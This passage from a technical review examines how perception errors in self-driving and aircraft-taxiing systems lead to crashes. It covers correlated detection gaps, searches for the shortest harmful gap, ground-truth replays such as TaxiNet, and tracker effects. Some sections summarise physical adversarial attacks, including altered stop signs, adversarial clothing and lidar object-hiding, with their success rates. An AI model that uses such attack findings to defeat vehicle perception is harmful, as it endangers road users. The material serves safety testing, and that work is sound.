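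This multiplication is correct only if misses are independent once the state is known. Corso and colleagues make the same assumption in their weights, and it is often false. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a case from KITTI in which a laser-based detector follows a distant car, loses it for three time steps and then finds it again. They think the likely causes were the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs laser light. If each detection had an independent 5% chance of failing, the probability of three failures in a row would be one in 8,000.

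The same assumption can cause errors in the car's own tracker. In Motro and Ghosh's calculation, a tracker that models misses as independent gives the undetected car an 11% chance of still existing after the three misses, while one that models misses as likely to persist gives it an 87.5% chance.

The probability of a long run of misses depends strongly on how persistent misses are. If the overall miss rate stays at 1% and r is the probability that a miss follows a miss, the probability that the detector misses 20 images in a row, starting from a given image, is 0.01 × r¹⁹.

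| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a gap | Probability of 20 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 image | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 50% | 2 images | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 10 images | 0.0014 |
| 99% | 100 images | 0.0083 |

The detector is 99% accurate in every row, so the engineer can learn almost nothing about the risk from its accuracy and has to look at how the misses are grouped. If a recording of 10,000 images contains 100 misses in ten separate blocks of ten, 90 of them are immediately followed by another miss, and r is 90%. If the 100 misses are all isolated, r is zero.

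Independence can also fail because the error model leaves out a cause. Suppose a detector misses half of all obstacles in fog and 0.5% otherwise, and 1% of driving is in fog. The overall miss rate is still about 1%. Even if misses are independent within each kind of weather, the probability of 20 in a row is about 0.01 × 0.5²⁰, or 10⁻⁸. Salay and colleagues allow for this in their format for safety arguments, which requires a separate miss rate for each condition that affects perception, along with how often the condition occurs.

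Innes and Ramamoorthy's model accounts for some of the persistence of perception errors, because an obstacle that is far away or partly hidden in one image usually still is in the next. It doesn't account for glare, paint or anything else outside the 14 numbers. They acknowledge that the method depends on a well-calibrated error model and that missing variables could undermine the calibration. Their probability estimate is therefore likely much too low. The crashes they found are more useful than the estimate, because an engineer can check each one.

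Adding persistence to the model takes only two numbers. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain that switches at random between "detected" and "missed". In its first setting, the average time before a gap in detection is two seconds and the average gap lasts a quarter of a second, so the car ahead goes undetected 11% of the time. The probability that a gap lasts longer than t seconds is e⁻⁴ᵗ, so 1.8% of gaps last more than a second, and one of these occurs about every two minutes.

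They also tried a setting where detection gaps start after a third of a second on average but last no longer than before. With a car ahead that kept changing speed, three common types of cruise controller could no longer keep a stable distance, and collisions occurred. A controller designed for these switching rates still worked. Frequent short gaps were enough to cause a crash, whereas Piazzoni and colleagues had found that the longest gap mattered more than the share of images with a detection.

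Yan and colleagues chose the rates by hand, and they note that real rates would change with weather, traffic and light. A two-state chain also assumes that a gap is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. This is doubtful for a vehicle that the detector fails to recognise at all. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 review, describes models based on recurrent neural networks, which can reproduce errors that stay correlated for longer.

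### Finding the shortest harmful gap

An engineer can also search for harmful errors without estimating how likely they are. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) start from a safe run with perfect perception and look for the smallest change to perception that causes a crash. They call these changes adversarial perception errors, by analogy with the tiny changes to an image that can make a classifier mislabel it.

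First, they hide one vehicle at a time for the whole run. If the car still drives safely, they drop that vehicle from the search. Like running M− for a single object, this can miss a vehicle that causes a crash only if it disappears at a particular moment.

For each vehicle that matters, the program then shortens the gap during which the vehicle is hidden. It uses bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. Suppose a run lasts 10 seconds and crashes if a certain vehicle is hidden throughout. The program hides the vehicle from 5 seconds to the end, and the run still crashes. Hiding it from 7.5 seconds causes no crash, but hiding it from 6.25 seconds does, so the latest harmful start lies between 6.25 and 7.5. After a few more runs, the program finds that this start is about 6.4 seconds. It then keeps the start fixed and moves the end earlier in the same way, from 10 seconds to 8.2 and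 eventually to 7.6, which leaves a gap of 1.2 seconds that still causes the crash. Finding each end to within a twentieth of a second takes about eight runs.

This may not be the shortest harmful gap in the run. The program fixes the latest possible start first, so it would not find an earlier, shorter gap, such as missing the vehicle for a tenth of a second at the third second, even if that would make the car pull out in front of it. Bisection also relies on the monotonicity condition that a longer gap is never safer. A precaution that takes little computation is to slide a short gap, such as half a second, along the whole run.

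The length of the shortest harmful gap depends on the tracker as well as the distance. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Another five misses lead to a crash, so the shortest harmful gap is 14 images. At high speed, even a very short gap can cause a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), hiding the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of highway runs.

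### Crashes with almost perfect perception

A long gap in detections is an obvious error that an ordinary accuracy test might catch. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore added a random search for errors that get a better perception score but still make the car crash. At each step, the program changes some of the misses back into detections, adds small errors in position and orientation, and computes the score. If the score has risen, the program simulates the run and keeps the change only if the car still crashes.

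They used two scores. One is the standard score for nuScenes, called NDS, which combines average precision with the typical errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The other also penalises long gaps, since trackers usually smooth over short ones:

NDS-t = (NDS + 1 − L) / 2

where L is the longest gap as a fraction of the time that an object is present. Searching for a high NDS-t gave these results:

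| Scenario | Misses after bisection | Misses after random search | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 63 | 0.55 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 0.05 m |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 | 2 | 0.21 m |
| Turning right | 70 | 6 | 0.14 m |
| Turning left | 48 | 1 | 0.12 m |

In the left turn, perception missed another vehicle only once and detected vehicles 383 times, with orientation errors of about 3 degrees, but the car still crashed. Small position errors were the main cause. In some cases, the search shifted these errors in one direction from one group of images to the next. If a stationary car seems to move 10 centimetres every tenth of a second, for instance, a tracker will estimate its speed at 1 m/s.

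Most of the errors the search found scored above the 99th percentile of the scores that BEVFusion, the detector under study, achieved on real recordings. An engineer judging by these scores alone would have rated this perception as exceptionally good.

It's less clear that these crashes could happen on a road. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the driving system until it didn't crash on any of 100 random samples from an error model of BEVFusion in each scenario. When they made small random changes to the harmful errors, the share of runs that crashed fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. The harmful patterns are therefore isolated among harmless ones.

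The error model nevertheless gave the harmful patterns fairly high likelihoods, between the 95th and 99th percentiles of real recordings. Even a pattern with a high likelihood relative to others can be very improbable. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6 × 10⁻²³. The risk depends on the combined probability of all harmful patterns, which Sadeghi and colleagues say is impossible to compute in practice because there could be a great many isolated patterns. Their error model also rates each object in each image separately, so it cannot rate misses as more likely because they come in a row.

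The simulation also left out other drivers' reactions. Sadeghi and colleagues recorded the paths of the other vehicles once and replayed them in every run, which made the search much faster. Replaying the paths hardly changed the results in their scenarios, because the vehicles interacted little. In dense traffic, a real driver might brake and prevent the crash, or swerve and cause a different one.

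### Generating errors for whole scenes

An error model that treats each object separately misses some common mistakes. For example, camera-based detectors often report one vehicle twice, at two distances along the same line of sight. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator that produces errors for a whole scene at once. The generator takes the true objects, a map and 32 random numbers for each possible detection, and returns a complete list of detections, including duplicates and objects that don't exist. Changing the random numbers gives a different set of plausible errors for the same scene.

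They trained a generator to imitate each of three detectors, using recordings that the detector had not been trained on, because a detector makes fewer mistakes on images it was trained on. The generators matched the precision of the real detectors 15% to 32% more closely than the best of the simpler models tested.

To find harmful errors, they connected the generator to a planner trained to imitate human drivers. Both are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a slight change in the random numbers would alter the planned path. The program adjusts the numbers for up to 100 steps, moving the path closer to another vehicle each time, and stops if there is a collision. No number may move more than κ standard deviations from its average.

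When the generator produced its most typical errors for a detector called BEVFormer, the planned path led to a collision in 3.4% of scenes. The search raised this to 4.5% with κ = 1 and to 6.2% with κ = 3, an increase of 85%. For another detector, Hanselmann and colleagues found that the harmful errors were about the same size as the errors that detector really made on the same recordings, or smaller.

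The limit of three standard deviations is modest for a single random number, but it still allows extremely unlikely patterns in which dozens of numbers reach the limit at once. Hanselmann and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising unlikely combinations during the search.

A more serious limitation for falsification is that these collisions occur only in the plan. The test ends once the planner has produced a path for the next three seconds from one set of detections. A real car would take new images along the way and could correct the plan, so a single bad set of detections might be harmless. Checking this would require running the planner in a closed loop, with errors that persist realistically from one image to the next.

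### Can the real network make this error?

Every crash found this way depends on an error that a program inserted, so it is a counterexample for the real system only if the real network makes the same error in the same situation. Real perception software can miss an object for a long time. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo drove with its own perception software in a simulator and hit a deer that it had failed to detect throughout an intersection. Out of 1,200 simulated drives, 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination, though perception wasn't the only cause.

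A high probability under the error model is weak evidence, because the model may be wrong. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves the same with the model as with its real perception. Testing this properly for a model trained on real data requires a physical car. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing. That comparison should include the lengths of gaps, since two models with the same miss rate can differ greatly in how often they produce long gaps.

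It is better to look for the error itself, starting with recordings. Suppose the search has found that a 1.2-second gap in detection causes a crash. The engineer runs the detector on every recorded approach with a similar distance and visibility, and notes the longest gap in each. A gap of 1.2 seconds or more shows that the network can fail for that long. If 500 approaches contain none, the probability of such a gap is below about 0.6% per approach, with 95% confidence. That isn't very reassuring, because a rate of 0.5% would still produce five such gaps in every 1,000 approaches.

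If the recordings contain no example, the engineer can go back to the image-based search, which now has a precise target. At 20 images a second, the detector has to miss the vehicle in 24 consecutive images, and the simulated run fixes the camera's position in each. The program varies colour, brightness and other parameters, generates the 24 images for each setting, and records the detector's highest confidence that the vehicle is there. The search tries to minimise this highest confidence, because if it is below the detection threshold, the detector misses the vehicle in all 24 images. When the search finds such a setting, the engineer puts the network back into the closed loop with it and checks that the car crashes.

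Small position errors are much harder to reproduce. The left-turn crash required hundreds of slightly wrong positions in a particular order, and a detector is unlikely to repeat that exact pattern. An engineer can simplify the pattern, for example by replacing the errors with a steady drift to one side, and test whether the car still crashes. If it does, the image search can look for images that cause a steady drift, which a real detector might well produce. If it doesn't, the original pattern may still expose a weakness in the planner or tracker that is worth fixing, but the engineer has no evidence that the real network could trigger it.

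## Starting from failures and swapping in perfect perception

An engineer can also work in the opposite order. A falsifier first runs the complete system with the real network and collects runs that break the specification. The engineer then replays each failure from the same start, replacing the network's output with ground truth, which is a single run of M+. If the replay is safe, the failure would not have happened without the perception errors. Correct perception alone would not have prevented the failure if the replay also breaks the specification.

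This order doesn't use M−, so it doesn't depend on constant error being the worst case. At the road crossing where one phantom vehicle makes the car stop in front of a truck, the subtraction excluded that starting condition. A falsifier that runs the complete system can still find the crash if the network produces the phantom, and with correct perception the car gets across. Such a crash also shows that the real network can make the error, at least on simulated images.

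### Keeping everything else the same

A replay isolates perception only if nothing else changes. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, when they tested Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They suspected the fusion software that merges its camera and radar readings. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 m ahead of the car. The radar reported a distance of 3.9 m, while the camera reported 11.8 m with low confidence. The fusion software relied on the camera and reported nothing ahead, so the car accelerated into the cyclist.

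Zhong and colleagues reran each crash once with a substitute fusion method that always picks the sensor reading closest to the truth. They call the original method an actual cause if replacing it prevents the crash while everything it doesn't influence stays the same. Delay was the hardest thing to hold constant, because messages between the simulator and Openpilot took longer when the computer was busy, and a crash could disappear in a rerun for that reason alone. They made the communication synchronous, with zero delay, in both the search and the replays. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the delays of a real car, whereas a fixed, realistic delay would also be fair and would include them.

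If the simulator isn't repeatable, both the original scenario and the replay with perfect perception need several runs. Crashes in nine of ten original runs and none of ten replays are convincing evidence that perception errors caused the crashes, but a difference of three crashes to one is too small to be convincing.

Zhong and colleagues found more than 150 crashes that the substitute prevented. Because it can only choose among readings the sensors produced, a crash usually still happens when the camera and radar are both wrong, and they discard it. A replay with the true positions would attribute that crash to perception. They argue that they never wrongly attribute a crash to the fusion software, though they can miss crashes that a different fusion method would have prevented. The first claim is slightly too strong, because picking the best sensor requires knowing the truth, and for some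 of these crashes there may be no real fusion software that would have done better.

### When the controller is also at fault

A safe replay shows that the perception errors were necessary for the failure, but the controller may have been just as necessary. Take the braking example again, with a camera that misses the obstacle until the radar takes over at 30 m. Suppose the controller also has a fault and brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the available 6. The car then crashes from all four of these starts:

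| Start | Perfect perception, original controller | Real perception, repaired controller | Perfect perception, repaired controller | What prevents the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 60 m | Safe | Crash | Safe | Correct perception |
| 18 m/s, 35 m | Crash | Safe | Safe | A repaired controller |
| 18 m/s, 50 m | Safe | Safe | Safe | Either one |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | Crash | Crash | Safe | Only both together |

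The ground-truth replay gives only the first column of results. The replay from 18 m/s and 50 m is safe, so an engineer might spend months retraining the network when a stronger braking command would have been enough. The replay from 20 m/s and 40 m ends in a crash, so the engineer might conclude that the network is not at fault, repair only the controller, and find that the car still crashes.

Mixed cases like these may be common. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two existing crash-search tools on Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. They judged each module given the input it received. For example, a planned path counted as an error if it hit an object that perception had reported. One tool found 98 crashes, 47 of which were not attributed to a single module, typically because several had erred.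 The other found 265, of which 190 were not attributed to a single module. Perception alone had erred in only 9 of the first tool's crashes and 6 of the second's. However, an error that comes before a crash may not have contributed to it, so replays could probably trace some of the mixed crashes to one module.

Correcting either of two perception errors alone may also fail to prevent a crash. Suppose a network misses a van stopped ahead and a car in the next lane. If the engineer corrects only the first error, the test car swerves around the van and hits the other car, and if she corrects only the second, it hits the van. An engineer who tests one correction at a time could conclude that neither error mattered, so it is safer to start with fully correct perception and put the errors back one by one.

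Switching to ground truth partway through the run similarly narrows down when the errors matter. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 60 m to stop has 1.3 seconds to spare before it must brake fully. Switching after that is too late to prevent the crash, so only the errors up to that moment need explaining.

### TaxiNet

The best-documented use of the ground-truth replay is on TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built to steer a plane along a runway. A camera on the right wing took pictures, and a neural network estimated from each one how far the plane was from the centreline and how far its heading was off. A handwritten controller turned these estimates into a steering angle. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane, using VerifAI and Scenic. Boeing didn't tell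 the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess in advance what was missing from them.

They varied six parameters. Three set the plane's starting position and heading, and the others were the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm. The plane started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 m of the line, which is impossible for a plane that starts 8 m away, so the testers used a weaker specification:

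F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5 m)

F stands for "eventually". The plane had to come within 1.5 m of the line within 10 seconds and then stay that close for the rest of the 30-second run.

The plane met the specification in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. The testers then replaced the network's two estimates with the true values and replayed the failed runs. Every replay met the specification, so they attributed all the failures to the network. They had chosen starting positions from which the plane could always reach the line in time, so a failed replay would have pointed to the controller. They didn't try the real network with a different controller. One that smoothed out sudden jumps in the estimates might also have prevented some failures.

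The replays didn't show why the network was wrong, so Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter. The plane did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along it, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. Puzzlingly, in clear weather the plane did well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 pm, although the pictures were still bright.

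The testers compared pictures and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. The testers ran a new series with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day, and then repeated it with shadows switched off in the simulator. The afternoon failures came and went as the shadow moved, and they disappeared when shadows were off.

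They then retrained the network on new simulated images, using as many as Boeing had used:

| Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes from a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but didn't fix the trouble at the crossing. Training on extra images of the crossing helped there, but the plane still typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse on the rest of the runway.

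Adding known failures to an existing training set worked less well. The testers took the network that scored 82% and trained it further with 20% more images. More random scenes raised the score to 85%. Images from the conditions where the network failed most left it at 82%, and images of the crossing lowered it to 73%. So finding the cause of a failure didn't guarantee a fix. The best version still failed in 14% of runs, and Fremont and colleagues stressed that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

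### Diagnosing the fault without ground truth

The shadow experiment depended on someone noticing the shadow. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) automate part of this in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, for a machine in operation, where no ground truth is available to swap in. Their simulated spacecraft uses a camera to find its position relative to an asteroid. The program checks for three possible faults: a scene that moves too fast, a damaged lens, and too little visible detail.

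It computes six indicators from the images, such as sharpness and the number of recognisable surface points. For each fault, it simulates 30 variations to learn which indicator values to expect in the spacecraft's current position. It then compares these predictions with the values it observes and updates the weight w of each fault by Bayes' rule:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · p(r | fault i) / Σ over j of wⱼ · p(r | fault j)

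where r is the observed set of indicators. Suppose the three faults start out equally likely, and the observation has a likelihood of 0.1 under fast motion, 0.3 under lens damage and 0.6 under missing detail. The weights become 10%, 30% and 60%. After a second observation with the same likelihoods, they are about 2%, 20% and 78%.

The program can also turn the spacecraft slightly to make the faults easier to tell apart. With severe faults this made no difference, since every method tested, including simple thresholds, found the right fault within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the version that chose its own movements succeeded in every case. Han and colleagues assume that only one fault is present at a time, so combined errors are as much of a problem here as in the replay. The program also can't identify a fault that isn't on its list, so if nobody had thought of shadows, it would have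 attributed TaxiNet's failures to something else.

### Systems in which perception is often not the cause

TaxiNet's controller only had to steer towards a line. Driving in traffic is harder, and a planner can fail even with perfect perception. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in the simulator CARLA, includes roadworks marked by cones and a large warning sign. The paper reports that removing the cones but leaving the sign lowered one planner's score from 100 to 0, even though the planner received the true positions of all objects. It had apparently learned to react to the usual arrangement of cones rather than to obstacles in general.

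Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted the failures of four planners trained as a whole, from camera images to planned path. On recorded drives from nuScenes, between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans came within 1 m of another object, which they count as a collision. The planner had failed to detect the object in 10.6% to 20.7% of these collisions. In 71% to 85%, it had detected the object but still planned a path too close to it. The rest involved things like debris, which the detection benchmark doesn't cover.

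These shares probably understate the role of perception. An object counted as detected if its reported centre was within 2 m of the true one, so a car placed 1.5 m too far to the side would still count. The shares depend heavily on this definition. One planner labels trucks and buses as cars, and its share of undetected objects would be 32.4% if a wrong label counted as a miss. There were also no replays with correct perception, so nobody knows how many of the plans would have been safe with it. As in Hanselmann and colleagues' test, the collisions occur only in the plan.

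*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* comes closer to a causal test. It tests Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that generates written reasoning and then a path, on pairs of CARLA scenes that are identical except that one contains a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. In scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the generated paths hit it. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal representation of the images identified almost without error which scenes had an obstacle.

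The planned distance depended mostly on the car's recent speed. Removing the speed history from the input changed the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The written reasoning also had little effect. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 m.

They then intervened in the path generator, which refines a path in small steps, by pushing the path at each step towards stopping short of the obstacle. When the intervention used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining collisions were with obstacles 8 m away, which was too close to stop. They also tested 24 closed-loop scenes in which the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle. The original model slowed a little but hit the vehicle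 in 13 of them, and with the intervention it hit none.

This intervention supplies a correct position and also forces the model to act on it, so it doesn't separate perception from control alone. A further test on new scenes separates them better. The original paths hit the obstacle in 65.0% of cases, compared with 6.0% when the intervention used the exact position and 11.7% when it used a position that a small added network estimated from the model's own internal representation. So most of the improvement came from using information the model already had. However, the estimate stopped working in a different simulator, and all the obstacles were simulated.

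Xiong and colleagues provide similar evidence for UniAD, one of their four planners. They added a monitor that reads the planner's internal data and brakes when a collision seems likely. In simulated emergencies, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, with UniAD's perception unchanged. Every scenario in that test was dangerous, though, so a monitor that braked far too often would also have done well.

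### When there is nowhere to insert the ground truth

The replay requires an interface, a point in the software where perception passes its output to the rest of the system in a form that a program can overwrite. M+, M− and the perception error models require one too. In TaxiNet the interface was two numbers, and in Apollo it is a list of objects. Nascimento and colleagues inject their errors at the interface so that the test doesn't depend on which sensor or algorithm a car uses. Systems in which a single network maps images to steering and braking have no such interface, and Wang and colleagues exclude them.

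Some planners can output a list of detected objects but don't use it to plan. UniAD, for example, plans from internal vectors, so correcting its list wouldn't change the path. Those vectors can also contain traces of objects missing from the list. Given a plan that would hit an undetected object and a harmless plan, a monitor that read only the vectors ranked the two correctly 82% to 89% of the time across Xiong and colleagues' four planners.

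Without an interface, an engineer can change the scene instead, for example by running matched pairs with and without an obstacle, or by switching off the shadow. If a change that only makes the obstacle easier to see prevents the crash, perception was probably involved. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes removing each object in turn from a simulated drive and rerunning the drive to see which objects influenced the car. *ROCAS* (2024) combines changes to the scene with changes to the software's settings to find the object that triggered an accident and the setting that allowed it.

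An engineer can also replace the whole network with a planner that takes a list of objects, such as the one in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), and give it the true list. If this planner drives safely from the same start, the crash was avoidable. The planner can therefore stand in for M+ when the aim is to discard starts where a crash was unavoidable, but it doesn't show whether the original network failed to detect the obstacle or failed to react to it. To find out which, the engineer has to look inside the network, as in the tests on Alpamayo-1.5.

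A substitute for M− is harder to find. Using blanked-out cameras for this may make a network respond unpredictably, because it wasn't trained on black images. Blanking them would also hardly have changed Alpamayo-1.5's plan, which is informative about the model but doesn't identify the starts where perception matters.

### Which order takes less computation

The choice depends mainly on how often the complete system fails. If a share p of random runs fail, finding the first failure takes 1/p full simulations on average, plus one replay that needs little compute. TaxiNet failed in 44.8% of runs, so two or three simulations were enough. Mapping the region of uncertainty first would have wasted time, especially since perfect perception prevented every failure and M+ would have excluded hardly any starts.

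Now suppose that failures are rare, and that a simulation without images takes a tenth of the computation of a full one. For the original braking problem, running M+ and M− on a grid of 2,501 starts takes as much computation as about 500 full simulations. If the region covers 7% of the starts and contains all the failures, random runs inside it find the first failure after 0.07/p full simulations on average. The two orders take the same amount of computation when

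1/p = 500 + 0.07/p

which gives a failure rate of about one in 540. At one in 10,000, starting from failures takes 10,000 full simulations and starting from the region takes about 1,200. A falsifier guided by the robustness value needs fewer runs than random sampling in either case, so the true break-even point will differ, but it still makes sense to begin with a few hundred full simulations and map the region only if they turn up little.

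A search for crashes of any kind mostly returns those caused by the weakest module, so it can produce a high failure rate but few of the failures an engineer wants. When Wang and colleagues tested one existing tool, 57 of the 75 single-module crashes it found came from prediction and only 6 from perception. They therefore changed the score that guides the search to reward errors in a chosen module and penalise errors in the others. Across repeated trials aimed at perception, their search found an average of 55 crashes in which only perception had erred, compared with 18 for the best existing tool.

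## Which perception errors turn out to be harmless

A perception error is harmless if the closed-loop run still meets the specification. Many of the errors an engineer finds are harmless. In the original braking experiment, for instance, three of the six misread starting conditions still led to safe runs. The engineer also needs to know why the run stayed safe, because a slightly longer error or a higher speed might have changed the outcome.

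The simplest harmless error leaves every command to the brakes and steering unchanged, so the run is the same as one without the error. Such errors are probably common. The braking controller that Cong and Luong studied considers only objects in a corridor 2.4 m wide and chooses one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. Switching the detector from low to high resolution changed the controller's score in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. In many of the other frames, the detector may have given the same answer at both resolutions, so they can't all be counted as harmless errors. The test also scored each frame separately, so it couldn't show effects that build up over time.

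Apart from errors about objects that are not in the way, most harmless errors have one of five explanations.

### Another sensor decides

The braking system in the original experiment used radar below 30 m, so Inception-v3's isolated error at 4.88 m had no effect on the brakes. Many cars continuously combine readings from several sensors instead of switching between them at a fixed distance. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on deliberate interference with the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. For each type of interference, they traced how an error could pass from the sensor to the vehicle's movements.

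In this analysis, an error in one sensor can usually affect the planner only if it overrides the other sensors' readings. Hiding an object from the camera leads to a collision only if the car relies on the camera alone. Misreading a traffic sign leads to a violation only if the car has no map that records the sign. Two experts traced each path from error to harm independently and then resolved their differences, so the results describe the conditions for harm but not how often those conditions occur.

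A correct second sensor doesn't help if the software ignores it, as in the Openpilot crash with the cyclist. An engineer can check whether a second sensor made a perception error harmless by rerunning the simulation with that sensor switched off. If the car now crashes, the sensor had prevented the crash, and the same error will be dangerous whenever the sensor fails or the obstacle is out of its range.

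### The error is shorter than the time to spare

Suppose a car without radar is travelling at 23 m/s and could first see an obstacle at 60 m. It brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as its camera detects the obstacle, and keeps braking. To stop, it needs

23² / (2 × 6) = 44.1 m

That leaves 15.9 m, which the car covers in 0.69 seconds. At ten frames a second it travels 2.3 m per frame, so six missed frames use up 13.8 m and are harmless. A seventh brings the total to 16.1 m. The car then has 43.9 m left and hits the obstacle at

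√(23² − 2 × 6 × 43.9) ≈ 1.5 m/s

| Missed frames | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.2 m | Stops 2.1 m short |
| 7 | 43.9 m | Hits at 1.5 m/s |
| 8 | 41.6 m | Hits at 5.5 m/s |
| 10 | 37.0 m | Hits at 9.2 m/s |

The seventh missed frame causes little more than a bump, but the eighth more than triples the impact speed.

The missed frames don't have to be consecutive to cause a crash. Suppose the controller releases the brakes whenever the camera loses the obstacle. The car's margin at any moment is

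m = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the remaining distance, v the speed and a the braking rate. While the car brakes fully, both terms shrink by the same amount and m stays constant. While it doesn't brake, m shrinks by v metres every second. Scattered misses therefore add up, though later ones matter less. A missed frame costs 2.3 m at 23 m/s but only 1 m at 10 m/s.

In the road-crossing simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, intermittent errors more than doubled the odds of a collision, even though they were very short. The program decided at random every 14.5 milliseconds whether to apply the error, so even at the highest probability, 50%, an unbroken stretch of errors lasted only 0.03 seconds on average. With intermittent and permanent errors taken together, error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not clearly change the odds, while a probability of 50% raised them to 8.5 times the baseline.

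A single gap can also have effects after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* simulated a car with lidar, a tracker, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. In one of six traffic scenarios, the car followed another on the highway and never crashed in 120 runs without added errors. When the researchers made the car ahead vanish from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision.

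These collisions happened after the car ahead had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began assessing the danger from scratch, so braking started an average of 0.6 seconds later than in the baseline. An engineer who compares only the length of the gap with the time to spare will underestimate the risk, because the controller also needs time to recover. The paper gives no collision rate for shorter gaps, so 0.4 seconds can't be treated as a safe limit.

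### Tracking fills the gap

A tracker like the one in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* keeps an object on its list through several missed frames, so a short gap in detection may never reach the planner.

The best-known evidence comes from stop signs. Several research groups had altered stop signs so that object detectors often missed them, but had measured only how often this happened. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured whether a car would drive past the sign. They filmed altered signs on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m and calculated how often each of four detectors missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and Openpilot's speed control, and deleted its detections of the sign at those rates.

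The detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the sign and the detector. Wang and colleagues tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting. In the settings where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for the altered one every time.

The car stopped because the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking point. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, the detector, YOLOv3, still recognised one of the altered signs in 90% of frames, and most of its misses came at greater distances.

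The 71% figure also overstates the effect of the alteration. It is an average over the nine distance ranges for an older detector, YOLOv2, which couldn't recognise even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 m. Its miss rate for the ordinary sign, averaged the same way, was 66%.

After ten runs without a violation, the true violation rate at any one setting could still be as high as 26%. The simulation also deleted each detection independently of the others, so at a miss rate of 60%, the probability of six misses in a row is only 5%. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes a tracker more likely to drop the sign.

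Wang and colleagues also tested alterations designed for the whole system instead of the detector alone. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the sign and the speed. The overall miss rate rose by only about a third, but it more than doubled at the distances where a miss could keep the car from stopping in time.

The reassuring result for the earlier signs didn't hold for pedestrians. When a pedestrian wore clothing designed to fool only the detector, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs on average. But Wang and colleagues report no runs with ordinary clothing, so some of these collisions may have had other causes.

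A tracker can also make errors worse, because the memory that makes a missed obstacle harmless also prolongs a false one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tracker can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. One of the trackers in the stop-sign study adds an object after four detections in a row and removes it after six misses in a row. If a phantom car appears in four frames in a row and then disappears, this tracker keeps it for the next five.

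### The error pushes the controller to the safe side

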